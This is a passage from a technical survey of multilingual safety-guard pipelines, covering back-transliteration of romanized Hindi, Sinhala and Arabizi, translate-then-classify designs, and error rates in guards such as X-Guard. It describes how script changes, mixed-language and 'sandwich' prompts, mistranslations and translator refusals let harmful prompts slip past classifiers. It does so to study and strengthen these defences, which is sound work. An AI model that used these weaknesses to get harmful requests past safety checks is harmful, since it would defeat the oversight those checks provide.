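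Estimating P(x | y), the probability of romanized text x given native-script text y, separately from P(y) is useful because the two estimates can use different data. Romanized sentences paired with native-script versions are rare, since people romanize mostly in private messages and have no reason to write the same message in both scripts. But a list of words with their common romanizations is enough to estimate P(x | y), and ordinary Hindi text is enough to estimate P(y).

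Take the word "hai" in the medicine question and in "aap kaise hai" ("how are you", in the polite form). Suppose that people who mean है type "hai" 90% of the time, and that people who mean हैं do so 30% of the time and otherwise mostly type "hain". With invented but plausible values for how well each word fits its sentence, the calculation is:

| Typed text | Candidate | P(x given y) | P(y) in this context | Product |
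|---|---|---|---|---|
| dawai expire ho gayi hai | है | 0.9 | 0.50 | **0.450** |
| dawai expire ho gayi hai | हैं | 0.3 | 0.10 | 0.030 |
| aap kaise hai | है | 0.9 | 0.02 | 0.018 |
| aap kaise hai | हैं | 0.3 | 0.60 | **0.180** |

The converter outputs है for the medicine question and हैं for the greeting, even though both are typed "hai". A converter given only that word would have to produce the same spelling both times.

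### Rule tables, single words and whole sentences

The simplest converters use a table that maps Latin letters to native ones. They are fast and predictable, and they work well if the writer follows the same table, but hardly anyone does. Under ITRANS, the systematic scheme for Indian scripts, the Hindi words in the medicine question come out as मेरि दवै and हो गयि है, with only "ho" and "hai" converted correctly. To get मेरी दवाई, the user would have to type "merI davAI", with capitals for the long vowels.

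Neural converters learn the correspondences from examples. The team that built the IndicLID language identifier also built IndicXlit, one of the most widely used converters. *Aksharantar* (Madhani, Parthan and colleagues, 2022) describes IndicXlit and its training data, a set of 26 million word pairs in 21 languages that is also called Aksharantar. A program mined most of these pairs from existing text, and annotators supplied about 450,000. Speakers of 12 of the languages checked samples of the mined pairs and accepted 89% on average.

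IndicXlit has 11 million parameters, which is small by current standards. It takes a word as a sequence of letters, with a tag for the target language, and generates the native spelling one character at a time. On Dakshina's single-word test, it got an average of 60.6% of words exactly right, compared with 51.8% for the earlier models of Roark and colleagues. For Hindi, the figure rose from 50.0% to 60.6%.

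Madhani and colleagues then added information about how common each candidate is. They kept the four best candidates for each word and ranked them by

F = 0.9 × T + 0.1 × P

where T is IndicXlit's own score and P is a score for the word's frequency in ordinary text. This raised accuracy on Hindi from 60.6% to 72.4%. The frequency score acts like P(y) in the noisy-channel form, but for a single word without its neighbors. It therefore helps to reject spellings that are not Hindi words at all, but it cannot tell है from हैं.

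Accuracy depends heavily on the kind of word. On a more varied test in 19 languages, IndicXlit got 69.7% of frequent words right, 59.1% of words sampled to include rare letter patterns, 43.4% of Indian names and 38.3% of foreign names. Ranking by frequency raised accuracy by almost 10 points on frequent words but by only 1.5 on foreign names. Accuracy was lowest on names even though they make up most of the mined training data. Madhani and colleagues were not surprised by the result for foreign names, whose spelling matches their sound less closely, but had no explanation for the low accuracy on Indian names.

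About 60% of the IndicXlit errors examined in seven languages involved vowels, including confusion of long and short ones, and 25% involved similar consonants. IndicXlit also transliterated abbreviations as words, turning "wsd" into something like "vasd" instead of spelling out the letters. A few of the counted errors were acceptable alternative spellings. All the test words were clean and monolingual, so accuracy on chat messages is probably lower.

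Generating one character at a time is also slow. *NADIR* (2026) presents a model that avoids this. On the Hindi part of the Aksharantar test, it took 10 seconds, compared with 131 for IndicXlit, but its word accuracy was lower (54.0% versus 58.2%).

Sentence-level converters use the surrounding words as well. They are usually scored by word error rate, which is the number of words substituted, left out or added, divided by the number of words in the correct text. Roark and colleagues compared word-by-word and sentence-level conversion on sentences that native speakers had romanized by hand. Converting each Hindi word separately gave a word error rate of about 25%. A noisy-channel model cut this to 11%, and a neural model that processed whole sentences cut it to 15.8%. For Bangla, using context reduced the rate from at least 32.5% to 18.6%.

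The word-by-word error rate of 25% looks much better than the 50% for the same kind of model on Dakshina's word list because the list counts every recorded spelling of every word once, including odd ones, while sentences consist largely of common words. The sentence figures also leave out digits, punctuation and anything originally in Latin letters, all of which a pipeline has to handle. When Roark and colleagues included these, the lowest error rate rose from 11% to 15.3% for Hindi and from 18.6% to 25.8% for Bangla.

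Context can help only if the converter receives enough of it. *Modeling Romanized Hindi and Bengali* (2025) tested sentence-level converters for the two languages and found more character errors on inputs of fewer than five words. If the pipeline splits the medicine question at every change of language, the converter gets "Meri dawai" and "ho gayi hai", which are only two and three words long. It would work better to send the whole clause, including "expire", and mark that word to be left unchanged.

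### The IndoNLP 2025 shared task

*IndoNLP 2025* (Sumanathilaka, Anuradha and colleagues, 2025) describes a shared task on back-transliteration, in which teams built systems for the same problem and the organizers scored them on the same data. Eleven teams registered and four submitted systems, two for Sinhala and one each for Hindi and Malayalam. Each language had a test set of general typing patterns, with 5,000 or 10,000 items, and a 5,000-item test set of ad-hoc typing, with many missing vowels and irregular spellings.

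The table gives the word error rate and the character error rate, which is the same measure applied to single characters.

| System | Word errors, general | Word errors, ad-hoc | Character errors, general | Character errors, ad-hoc |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sinhala, dictionary and language model | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Sinhala, adapted translation model | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Sinhala, rule table | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
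| Hindi, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 | 0.19 | 0.26 | 0.07 | 0.12 |
| Malayalam, word by word | 0.35 | 0.67 | 0.07 | 0.23 |

The rule table replaces the longest match of up to three letters with the corresponding Sinhala character and copies anything without a match. It got about one character in five wrong, which left errors in two words in three.

The best Sinhala system works in stages:

1. It looks up each romanized word in a dictionary that lists the Sinhala words it could stand for, and uses rules for words that are not listed.
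2. Where there are several candidates, it forms every possible combination of them. Five ambiguous words with two candidates each give 32 sentences.
3. A language model for Sinhala estimates how well each candidate fits its sentence. The system multiplies these probabilities and keeps the sentence with the highest product.

The number of combinations grows exponentially, so the system splits sentences with three or more ambiguous words into overlapping chunks. Each chunk takes about a second, which is slow for a check that has to run before every answer.

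The gain from context is clearest on a test that Sumanathilaka and colleagues built from 22 ambiguous words, such as "adaraya", each with two meanings. The system that uses context reached an F1 between 0.92 and 0.96, depending on the version and the test set. Three others, built on rules, word statistics or a small neural model, scored between 0.33 and 0.38.

The word error rate of 0.09 may be too optimistic for real messages. The dictionary comes from a dataset in which a program used typing rules to generate 7.1 million romanized spellings of 440,024 Sinhala words. The lead organizers of the shared task helped create the system, and one of them also helped create the dataset. The organizers built the test sets partly from public data and partly by generating new samples. If the same typing rules shaped both the dictionary and the tests, that would explain why missing vowels made almost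 no difference.

Results for different languages are not directly comparable. The Hindi and Malayalam systems had nearly the same character error rate on general typing, but the Malayalam system had almost twice the word error rate. Malayalam words are longer, so a single wrong character makes more text count as wrong. The Malayalam system also converted each word separately, and its word error rate nearly doubled when writers dropped vowels. The Hindi system processed whole sentences and was affected much less. However, with only one system per language, the effect of the method can't be separated from the effect of the language.

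Mixed text is even harder to convert. The best converter tested by Sumanathilaka and colleagues had a BLEU score of 77.6 on Sinhala sentences with ambiguous words and 49.3 on similar sentences that also contained English. BLEU measures how many word sequences match a reference text, on a scale from 0 to 100. The score dropped partly because the converter also had to translate the English words into Sinhala, which a safety pipeline would not need at this step.

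No team in the shared task used a large frontier model, and current ones may do considerably better. But running one on every prompt just to restore the native script would cost about as much as using it to check the prompt's safety directly.

### Arabizi

Arabizi is Arabic written in Latin letters and digits. The digits stand for sounds that Latin letters don't cover and often resemble the Arabic letter, such as 7 for ح and 3 for ع. For example, "mar7aba" is مرحبا ("hello"). A converter that passes digits through unchanged would split this word in two, while one that treats every digit as a letter would corrupt real numbers, such as a dose or a date.

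Arabic script normally leaves out short vowels, while Arabizi usually includes them, so the converter has to decide which ones to drop, which is the opposite of the problem in Sinhala. Urdu and Sindhi, which use scripts related to Arabic, were the hardest languages in Dakshina's single-word test. The best models got about 63% of the words wrong in both, compared with 50% in Hindi.

Roark and colleagues point out that Arabic dialects have no standard spelling even in Arabic script, so one romanized input may have several correct outputs. Speakers also mix these dialects with French and English. Error rates from South Asian languages are therefore a poor guide to how well a pipeline would restore Arabizi.

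### How often the deciding words survive

A safety check rarely depends on every word of a prompt. Often two or three words decide whether a request is harmful, for instance a verb and its object. If each word has probability e of coming out wrong, and errors are independent, the probability that k deciding words all survive is

(1 − e)ᵏ

With the error rates from the shared task, this gives:

| System and typing | One word | Two words | Three words |
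|---|---|---|---|
| Sinhala, best system, ad-hoc | 91% | 83% | 75% |
| Hindi, general | 81% | 66% | 53% |
| Hindi, ad-hoc | 74% | 54% | 40% |
| Malayalam, ad-hoc | 33% | 11% | 4% |

If a safety check depends on two words of informally typed Hindi, both would be converted correctly only about 54% of the time. This rough estimate assumes that errors are independent, which they probably aren't, because someone who drops vowels in one word tends to drop them in the next. If errors cluster in some prompts, both words would be correct more than 54% of the time, though never more than 74%.

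A wrongly converted word can also remain understandable. If the converter writes मेरि instead of मेरी, a guard will probably still interpret it correctly, just as an English reader understands "recieve". The low character error rates suggest that many errors are of this kind. An error that produces a different real word, such as "aid" for "love", is worse because the sentence still looks normal, with nothing to alert the guard to the mistake.

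The words that decide a safety check, such as slang, drug names and place names, may be harder to convert back to their native script than the average word. They are rarer than words like "my" or "is", and IndicXlit did much worse on names and somewhat worse on unusual words.

### Whether restored text works better than romanized text

Conversion accuracy doesn't show whether a model handles restored text better than romanized text. Jawad, Jim and colleagues (2026) tested this in *5-DIALECTS-BN*, a dataset of 6,000 sentences in five regional dialects of Bangla. Language models translated the sentences into English from Bengali script and from a romanized version. The models did worse on the romanized version, so Jawad and colleagues converted it back to Bengali script and had two of the models translate it again.

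They measured translation quality with chrF++, which compares short sequences of characters and words with a reference translation:

| Model | Original Bengali script | Romanized | Restored by rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62.1 | 57.8 | 55.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 29.4 | 23.2 | 22.5 |

Restoring the script recovered none of the loss, and both models did slightly worse on the restored text than on the romanized text. The models have probably seen plenty of informal romanized Bangla, but little Bengali script with this kind of misspelling.

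Jawad and colleagues used a fixed table to reverse romanization letter by letter. It got 14% to 21% of characters wrong and restored only 2% to 14% of the sentences exactly. The romanization writes short and long "i" the same way, for example, and merges several kinds of "n", so the table has to make the same choice every time, whatever the sentence. Because the table ignores context, the experiment does not establish their conclusion that romanization destroys information irreversibly.

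People can recover much more. When building Dakshina, Roark and colleagues had annotators convert the romanized sentences back to the native script. On average, the result differed from the original in only 5.4% of characters, including harmless differences in punctuation and digits. Readers can therefore fill in most of the missing distinctions from context, at least in Wikipedia sentences in standard languages, which are easier than dialect. A learned converter that uses context might also succeed where the table failed.

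Lost information also cannot be the only reason for the lower scores. Jawad and colleagues repeated the test with ISO 15919, a formal standard that uses accents and dots to distinguish letters that informal romanization merges. Gemini still lost 4.2 points, almost as much as the 4.6 it lost with the simpler scheme in the same comparison. Text in ISO 15919 can be converted back to Bengali script exactly, which should help, but ordinary users don't write that way.

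The experiment measured translation, not safety, and a guard might respond differently. It only has to detect that a request is harmful, so it may still work despite errors that ruin a translation. But a guard trained on little romanized text might gain more from the change of script than Gemini did. In Kabir and colleagues' Bangla tests, PolyGuard missed about half as many unsafe prompts in Bengali script as in Latin letters, while Llama Guard 3 would have gained mainly through fewer false positives.

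A search found no study that measured a guard's recall and false positives with and without a back-transliterator in front of it. In *Scripts Through Time*, a survey of how language researchers use transliteration, Jayakumar, Halder and Dabre (2026) mention that a change of script can get past safeguards trained on formal writing. But safety is not among the five reasons they list for adding transliteration to a system.

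The Bangla prompts of Kabir and colleagues would suit such a test because each one exists in both scripts with the same label. The romanized versions were made by machine, and their consistent spelling would probably make the converter look better than it is, so someone would first have to romanize the prompts by hand.

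## Translating the prompt to English before the check

A pipeline can go further than restoring the script and translate the whole prompt into English, the language that most safety classifiers handle best. Researchers call this translate-test, because the translation happens when the classifier is in use. Let T be the translator and C an English classifier that gives each text a score between 0 and 1. The score of a prompt x is then

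s(x) = C(T(x))

and the pipeline blocks x if the score exceeds a threshold. The classifier never receives x itself. If T turns a harmful prompt into a harmless English sentence, even a perfect classifier will let it through.

In the alternative, translate-train, developers translate labeled English examples into other languages, train the classifier on them, and run it on prompts as users wrote them. Many multilingual guards are trained this way. According to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), guards such as PolyGuard, which covers 17 languages, and Qwen3Guard, which covers 119, rely substantially on machine-translated English safety data. *IndicGuard* (2026) describes the same approach for ten Indian languages, using Google Translate. For *CREST* (2025), developers grouped 100 languages by similarity and translated the training data into only 13 of them, expecting the guard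 to generalize to the rest.

Translate-train uses the translator once, before deployment, so developers can check for bad translations and remove them. Translate-test translates every prompt, and nobody reviews the translation before the classifier scores it. But translate-test works with any English classifier, and developers can switch to a better translator without retraining the classifier.

### A test on toxic comments in 17 languages

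*Translate, then Detect* (Bell, Sánchez and colleagues at Meta, 2025) compared translate-test with direct classification. The researchers combined five translation systems and nine toxicity classifiers into 27 pipelines and ran them on ten datasets of human-written, human-labeled comments. The translators were GPT-4o, Gemma 3 4B, Llama 3.1 8B, a version of Llama 3.1 8B fine-tuned for translation, and NLLB, a dedicated translation model. Eight of the classifiers were small models trained on labeled comments, and the ninth was Llama 3.1 8B, prompted to act as a judge.

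They scored most pipelines by AUC, the area under the curve that plots recall against the false positive rate as the threshold changes:

AUC = ∫ TPR(t) dFPR(t)

Here TPR(t) and FPR(t) are the recall and the false positive rate at threshold t. AUC also equals the probability that a randomly chosen toxic comment gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Suppose two toxic comments score 0.9 and 0.4, and two harmless ones score 0.6 and 0.1. The toxic comment scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. A perfect classifier has an AUC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5.

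AUC allows a comparison without choosing a threshold, but a working guard needs one. A pipeline with a good AUC can still have poor recall at the low false positive rate that a service can tolerate.

The table shows the best AUC for each method. "Matching data" means the classifier's training data came from the same source as the test comments.

| Language | Direct, matching data | Direct, other data | Translated to English |
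|---|---|---|---|
| Amharic | 0.88 | – | 0.99 |
| German | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| Spanish | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| French | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Italian | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| Russian | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Turkish | 0.94 | 0.75 | 0.96 |
| Levantine Arabic | – | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| Portuguese | – | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| Thai | – | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| Ukrainian | – | 0.64 | 0.85 |
| Hebrew | – | 0.44 | 0.44 |
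| Hindi | – | 0.46 | 0.44 |
| Kannada | – | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Malayalam | – | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| Tamil | – | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| Telugu | – | 0.43 | 0.49 |

Translation outperformed classifiers trained on other data in 13 of 16 languages, but outperformed those trained on matching data in only three of seven. Scores in the second comparison were usually close, with French and Italian equal to two decimal places, and translation did much worse only in Russian.

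Bell and colleagues picked the best pipeline for each language after seeing the results, and translation had more combinations to pick from. This favors translation somewhat, but not enough to explain the result. When they used the same classifier for both methods and chose only the translator, translation still won in 12 of 16 languages.

A bigger problem is that both methods scored an AUC below 0.5, worse than random guessing, in the last six rows. Four of the 13 wins (Kannada, Malayalam, Tamil and Telugu) therefore compare two pipelines that didn't work. An AUC below 0.5 can also mean that someone reversed the labels, in which case those four wins would become losses and the Hindi loss would become a win. Without the six languages, translation won in nine of ten, by about 0.1 on average over all ten. That is good evidence for European languages, Turkish and Thai, but the study provides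 almost no evidence about Hindi and the other Indian languages.

The same problem affects the study's finding that, with one fixed classifier for each method, translation helped less for languages with little text on the web and for languages that the translator handled poorly. Bell and colleagues warn that translation could therefore widen the gap between well-covered and poorly covered languages. This is plausible, since a bad translation gives the classifier little usable information. But six of the seven languages with the least web text are the six with an AUC below 0.5, so the trend is hard to separate from whatever went wrong in those datasets. The seventh, Amharic, fits the trend badly and is worth rechecking, because translation with a small general-purpose model reached 0.99, the highest score in the table.

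Translating the prompt to English before the check improved Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy as the judge in six of the seven low-resource languages. Translation would probably be less necessary with a current model.

### From toxic comments to harmful requests

Translate-test could do worse on harmful requests than on toxic comments. A toxic comment insults or threatens somebody, often in words that are offensive by themselves, so it is still toxic if the translator replaces one insult with another. A harmful request can be polite, and it may become harmless if the translator gets the object of the request wrong. Translate-test could also do better on requests, because people often word them more plainly than insults, and plain text is easier to translate.

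In a test closer to a guard's task, Nawal and colleagues had GPT-4o label model answers as harmful or not, once in the original language and once in translation. For 163 answers to requests in Igbo, the two labels agreed 72.4% of the time. GPT-4o labeled 46.6% of the originals harmful, compared with 57.1% of the translations. Agreement was higher for Swahili (83.1%) and Lao (82.7%). GPT-4o again labeled more of the translations harmful, although the difference for Lao was not statistically significant.

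Translation seems to help on balance, but it also changes some labels from harmful to safe. In Igbo, 31 answers changed from safe to harmful and 14 changed the other way. Those 14 are about 18% of the answers that GPT-4o had labeled harmful in the original. For Swahili and Lao, the share is 8% or 9%. The comparison does not show which label was right when the two differed. It also used answers, which are longer than most prompts and so give a judge more chances to find something harmful.

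Translating a prompt to English can raise its harm score without making the score more accurate. *Apertus* (2025), the report on an open multilingual model, gives the example of a Portuguese prompt containing a short dialogue in which one person threatens to break the other, who laughs and says "let's go". OpenAI's moderation tool did not flag the Portuguese prompt, but translating it to English raised the violence score by 0.90. Taken literally, the dialogue contains a threat that the tool missed in Portuguese, but the laughter suggests two friends joking.

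The worse a guard handles the original language, the more translation to English can help. Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026), in *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, tested guards that approve or block each action of an AI agent. They translated the user's request into other languages and left everything else unchanged, including the action. Across nine guards with fewer than 13 billion parameters, the share of verdicts that changed exceeded each guard's normal random variation by an average of 1.5 percentage points for French, rising to 4.4 for Amharic. When the request was translated, mid-sized open guards tended to block more harmless actions, and some small ones missed more attacks. The verdicts of Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash hardly changed.

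A service that uses a frontier model as its guard may therefore gain little from translating first. However, Gemini gave the same verdicts when Demirkiran and Ernstberger removed the request, so its consistent verdicts don't show how well it understands requests in Amharic. They suggest translating before the check for guards that block too much, but they didn't test this.

### How a translation can lose the harm

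The simplest failure is mistranslating a key word. Zhang and colleagues found several such errors in MultiJail, a widely used set of harmful prompts translated from English into nine languages. In one translation, "hot-wire a car" had become "warm a car". Native speakers rated 945 of the Chinese, Thai and Bengali translations and found that 40 were poor or unintelligible and another 66 had notable problems, together 11% of those rated.

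Most of these errors made little difference to safety. Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in how much harder a prompt was for models to handle safely in another language than in English, but the serious mistranslations were concentrated among the extreme cases. Average translation quality is therefore a poor guide to a guard's recall, because a translator can be good overall and still fail on the few words the verdict depends on. The 11% doesn't carry over directly to a pipeline that translates into English, because these translations were from English.

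Current models make fewer such errors on clean text. Demirkiran and Ernstberger used Gemini 3.8 Flash to translate 58 user instructions into German, French and Turkish, and automatic checks filtered out bad candidates. People then read the translations along with 406 English variants of the same instructions. Of these 580 texts, they rejected none and repaired one. But the instructions were ordinary office tasks, such as finding a hotel or summarizing appointments, and had none of the slang or evasive wording that a safety check must handle.

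Slang and insults are harder to translate. In *Toxicity-Aware Few-Shot Prompting for Low-Resource Singlish Translation*, Ge, Chua and colleagues (2025) translated comments into Malay, Chinese and Tamil from Singlish, a variety of English spoken in Singapore that mixes in Malay, Hokkien and other languages. To preserve the offensiveness, they gave GPT-4o mini up to 20 example translations that people had selected or written for that purpose. Annotators rated 200 translations from 1 to 5 for meaning and tone. The average was 4.09 for Malay, 3.83 for Chinese and 2.49 for Tamil.

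The Tamil translations often had the right meaning but the wrong tone. Annotators reported softened insults and polite forms in place of rude ones. Strict raters may explain part of the low score, since only two people rated the Tamil and even the human reference translations averaged 3.30. But softening is still a serious error for a safety check, because the output is fluent and nothing in it suggests that the original was worse.

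Such errors are commonly checked for by back-translation, in which a model translates the result back into the original language and a program compares the two versions. *Not Safe for All* (2026) used this method on translated prompts for image generators. A moderation tool gave the same verdict on the original and the back-translated version 98.9% of the time, and the average score hardly changed. This is the best evidence that translation usually preserves harm, but Ge and colleagues' results show why it may be too optimistic. On the 20 example sentences, Tamil had the highest back-translation similarity of the three languages (80.5 out of 100), even though annotators rated the Tamil translations by far the worst. A model that translates a softened insult back into Singlish can restore the rudeness, whereas the guard in a pipeline receives only the softened version.

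Translation can lose some meaning even when every word is correct. Zhang and colleagues asked native speakers about 30 perfectly translated prompts that were still unusually hard for models to handle safely. The speakers found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12 of them. Five of those 12 came across as less threatening or less specific, or had a different level of formality. The sample is small. Speakers of the same language can also disagree about what counts as harmful, and a translator cannot settle that disagreement.

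Translators can also leave words untranslated. *CoVoSwitch* (2024) tested NLLB and an older translator, M2M-100, on artificially mixed text. When the target was English, they kept more than 90% of the words that were already English, as they should in this pipeline. But they sometimes ignored the target language and returned the mixed sentence unchanged. One Welsh-English output also contained two words that appeared in neither original sentence.

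If the medicine question came back as "My dawai has expired", the guard would still have to interpret "dawai", the word for what has expired. In a harmful prompt, the verdict might depend on the untranslated word. The pipeline could run language identification on the output to catch leftovers, but those tools perform worst on single words.

Errors that add harm seem less of a worry. *Omnilingual MT* (2026) measured how often translators made sentences more toxic in 207 languages and concluded that they reliably preserve the toxicity of the source. All the source sentences were non-toxic, so this suggests that translation rarely causes false positives on ordinary text. It doesn't show whether toxic text stays toxic.

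### When the translator refuses the text

Large language models translate well, but their safety training sometimes makes them refuse to translate harmful text. In a safety pipeline, this can let a harmful prompt through, because the English classifier receives a refusal such as "I'm sorry, I can't translate that" instead of a translation and scores the refusal as safe.

How often a model refuses to translate depends on the text. *MultiSlav* (2025) reports that GPT-3.5 returned nothing for 0.55% of translations on a benchmark of ordinary sentences, and PaLM-2 for 0.12%. The refused sentences all concerned subjects such as drugs, explosives or killing. *When the Gold Standard isn't Necessarily Standard* (2025) found that Llama-3.1-8B refused to translate up to 8% of internet users' posts in two datasets. Refusals became more common when the instructions asked the model to preserve profanity,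 as a safety pipeline needs it to do. The rate on harmful prompts is likely to be higher still.

A pipeline could treat a refusal to translate as a warning and block the prompt, but refusals are inconsistent. In the MultiSlav tests, one model translated "When the official arrived, the apartment exploded" into Polish but blocked it for Czech. A user who quotes a news story could trigger the same filter.

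A filter can also miss a translator's refusal. *HaloGuard 1.0* reports that a translator used to prepare the guard's training data wrote a refusal in Swahili. The filter looked for English phrases, so the refusal went into the data with a harmless label. The developers then added a second model to check that each translation kept the intent of the original, but in an Amharic trial it rejected 29 of 30 translations that a manual review found accurate. They switched the check off for Amharic, Hausa and Yoruba. Automatic checks may therefore be least reliable in the languages where translations most need checking.

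Bell and colleagues tried to prevent the refusals by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on TowerBlocks, a collection of translation examples. They counted refusals with a separate classifier, and the fine-tuned model refused less in every language. For five languages, people then checked a sample of the texts that the classifier had marked as refused by the original Llama. The classifier was right every time in Thai and German but only 40% of the time in Levantine Arabic, so it overcounted refusals in some languages. The fine-tuned model translated every text in the sample.

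The AUC rose in 11 of 17 languages, mostly well-covered ones, but tended to fall in low-resource languages, so fewer refusals did not always mean better detection. Fine-tuning on translation examples may have made Llama worse in languages that the examples covered poorly.

Conventional translation systems avoid this problem because they don't refuse to translate harmful text. *CultureGuard* (2025) uses Google Translate for its training data partly for this reason. *Aligning Large Language Models to Low-Resource Languages through LLM-Based Selective Translation* (2025) combines both kinds of translator. A guard model first labels the English text, then Google's system translates the unsafe text and a language model translates the rest. A live pipeline can't do this because it translates prompts before checking them, so it doesn't yet know which ones are harmful when it chooses a translator.

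A conventional translator may also be less accurate than an LLM. In tests by Bell and colleagues, NLLB was not the best translator for any of the 17 languages, while GPT-4o was the best for nine, despite any refusals. *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (2026) argues that models should judge the material they are given even when the task itself, such as translation, is harmless. If developers follow this advice, their models will more often refuse to translate harmful prompts, which may make it harder to choose between the two kinds of translator.

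### When the translator answers the text

A language model can also mistake the text for an instruction and respond to it instead of translating it. *FilBench* (2025), a benchmark for Filipino, reports that a model asked to translate "Do you think we'll have good weather tomorrow?" replied that it was hard to say. Given the medicine question, such a translator might write "No, throw it away," and the guard would then classify that advice instead of the question.

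Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs can be easily Confused by Instructional Distractions*, measured how often this happens. They asked six models to translate English texts that looked like tasks, with 100 texts of each kind, and had GPT-4o judge whether each output was a real translation. The table gives the share of texts translated correctly.

| Text to translate | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 8B |
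|---|---|---|---|
| Math problems | 96% | 92% | 58% |
| Requests for code | 77% | 82% | 35% |
| Multiple-choice reasoning | 72% | 70% | 28% |
| Multiple-choice questions about people | 26% | 44% | 9% |
| Long passage followed by a question | 7% | 9% | 0% |

When models failed to translate a long passage, they mostly answered the question at the end instead. GPT-4o failed more often on longer passages, translating 31% of those averaging 362 tokens but only 2% of those averaging about 3,000. Llama 3.1 70B improved only modestly when explicitly told to treat any questions in the input as text.

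These models date from 2024 and were translating out of English, so the exact figures are a poor guide to a pipeline built today. But the problem matters more here than in most uses of translation, because nearly everything users type into a chatbot is a question or an instruction. Models trained to reason at length may have a similar problem. *Evaluating o1-Like LLMs* (2025) found that one of them, QwQ, often explained the source sentence instead of translating it.

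A dedicated translator such as NLLB doesn't follow instructions, so it is unlikely to answer the prompt instead of translating it. With a general model, a pipeline can at least compare the lengths of the prompt and the translation, as Hwang and colleagues did in a second analysis. If a 700-token prompt produces a 20-token translation, something has gone wrong. This works less well for the medicine question, where a short answer is about as long as a translation.

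### Prompts that mix two languages

NLLB and similar systems take a tag that names the source language. No tag fits the medicine question, since half the words are English and NLLB's Hindi tag is for text in Devanagari. *Checks and Strategies for Enabling Code-Switched Machine Translation* (Gowda, Gheini and May, 2022) found that multilingual translators of this type performed badly when the input changed language, and that adding mixed examples to the training data made them more robust.

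General language models don't need a tag. *Code-Mixer Ya Nahi* (2024) tested GPT-3.5 on translating mixed text into English. The model's BLEU scores were 73.9 for Spanish-English, 49.9 for Hindi-English, 44.0 for Bengali-English, 43.2 for French-English and 27.7 for Gujarati-English. One worked example in the prompt added about two points for Hindi and four for Gujarati. The gap between Spanish and Gujarati is large, although scores from different datasets are not strictly comparable and some of the reference translations in the Hindi data were wrong.

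GPT-3.5 is long out of date, and a search found no comparable scores for 2025 or 2026 models translating mixed text into English. Two recent results are partly comparable. The Singlish ratings by Ge and colleagues cover mixed text, but the translations were from Singlish into other languages. In the Bangla dialect tests by Jawad and colleagues, Gemini 3 Flash did only slightly worse on romanized sentences than on Bengali script, which suggests that a strong model can translate romanized text directly.

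Comprehension tests give an indirect idea of how well newer models read mixed text. *Can Large Language Models Understand, Reason About, and Generate Code-Switched Text?* (Winata, Anugraha and colleagues, 2026) tested models on English trivia questions rewritten in 16 mixed forms, including romanized Hindi, Bengali, Marathi and Urdu combined with English. Scores fell by about 11% on average. GPT-4.1's F1 score fell relatively little, from 40.1 to 36.8, while that of the open model GPT-OSS-120B fell from 28.3 to 22.2. The questions are about obscure facts, so a model may fail on one because it misread a single name. Language models wrote the mixed versions, which may be easier or harder to read than what people type.

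Accuracy also depends on which language the sentence is mainly written in. In *Lost in the Mix*, Mohamed, Zhang and colleagues (2025) replaced nouns in English test questions with Arabic, German, French or Chinese ones, and every model became less accurate. Llama 3.1 70B dropped from 70% to between 66% and 67%. Putting English nouns into questions in other languages often raised accuracy. With Arabic questions, for example, Mistral 7B improved from 35% to 48%.

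Both findings affect when a pipeline should translate. If an English prompt contains a few foreign nouns, a sentence-level language identifier labels it as English and the pipeline leaves it untranslated, even though those nouns can determine whether the prompt is harmful. Ifebi and colleagues built their code-switched attacks this way. But the improvement with English nouns suggests that even a partly translated prompt may be easier for a weak guard to classify than the original.

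If a translator can't handle a mixed sentence, an obvious idea is to divide the sentence by language, translate the foreign parts and put everything back together. A search found no study that tested this on safety checks or on translation quality. The medicine question shows where it would go wrong. Dividing it at every change of language gives:

| Segment | Translated alone |
|---|---|
| Meri dawai | My medicine |
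| expire | expire |
| ho gayi hai | has become |
| can I still take it? | can I still take it? |

The result is "My medicine expire has become, can I still take it?" The Hindi verb phrase "expire ho gayi hai" combines an English word with Hindi auxiliaries, and the division splits it. A guard could probably still interpret this sentence, but a longer one with several such splits would be much harder to interpret. Translating by segment also requires a correct label for every word, which is hard to get for romanized text.

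As with back-transliteration, splitting only at the comma, to keep the clause whole, would work better. That should be enough when people switch languages between clauses or sentences, but when they switch inside a clause, the translator still has to handle mixed-language text.

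## Running the steps in a chain: how errors and delays add up

An error at any of these steps can cause the pipeline to miss a harmful prompt, and each step adds to the user's wait. Two published guards, X-Guard and Sentra-Guard, translate other languages into English and then check the English text. Their results give an idea of how much accuracy such a chain loses.

### X-Guard

Upadhayay and Behzadan (2025), in *X-Guard*, describe a guard with three modules:

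1. A language detector sends English text straight to the classifier and everything else to the translator. It also looks for "sandwich" prompts, which place one question between others in different languages.
2. A translator turns the text into English. It translates the questions in a sandwich prompt one at a time.
3. A safety classifier with 3 billion parameters writes a short assessment and then labels the text "safe" or "unsafe".

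The translator is mBART-50, an older model that could translate 49 languages into English. Upadhayay and Behzadan suspected that such models had been trained on little harmful text, so they fine-tuned mBART-50 on answers to harmful requests, translated into 132 languages by Google Cloud Translation. Its average BLEU score rose from 22.6 to 39.7 in languages it already covered and from 3.6 to a still low 19.1 in new ones.

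The test of the whole chain used 500 answers from a language model whose refusals had been removed. The answers were translated into the 132 languages. A group of other models had supplied the correct labels.

| Measure | English | 132 languages |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 97.2% | 70.4% |
| Recall | 96% | 65% |
| False positive rate | 1% | 23% |

The classifier and the underlying texts are the same in both columns, so the drop comes from the steps before the classifier. When the texts were in other languages, X-Guard missed about a third of the harmful ones it had caught in English. Its 70.4% accuracy is also only about 15 points higher than a guard would score by flagging everything, because 55% of the texts were unsafe.

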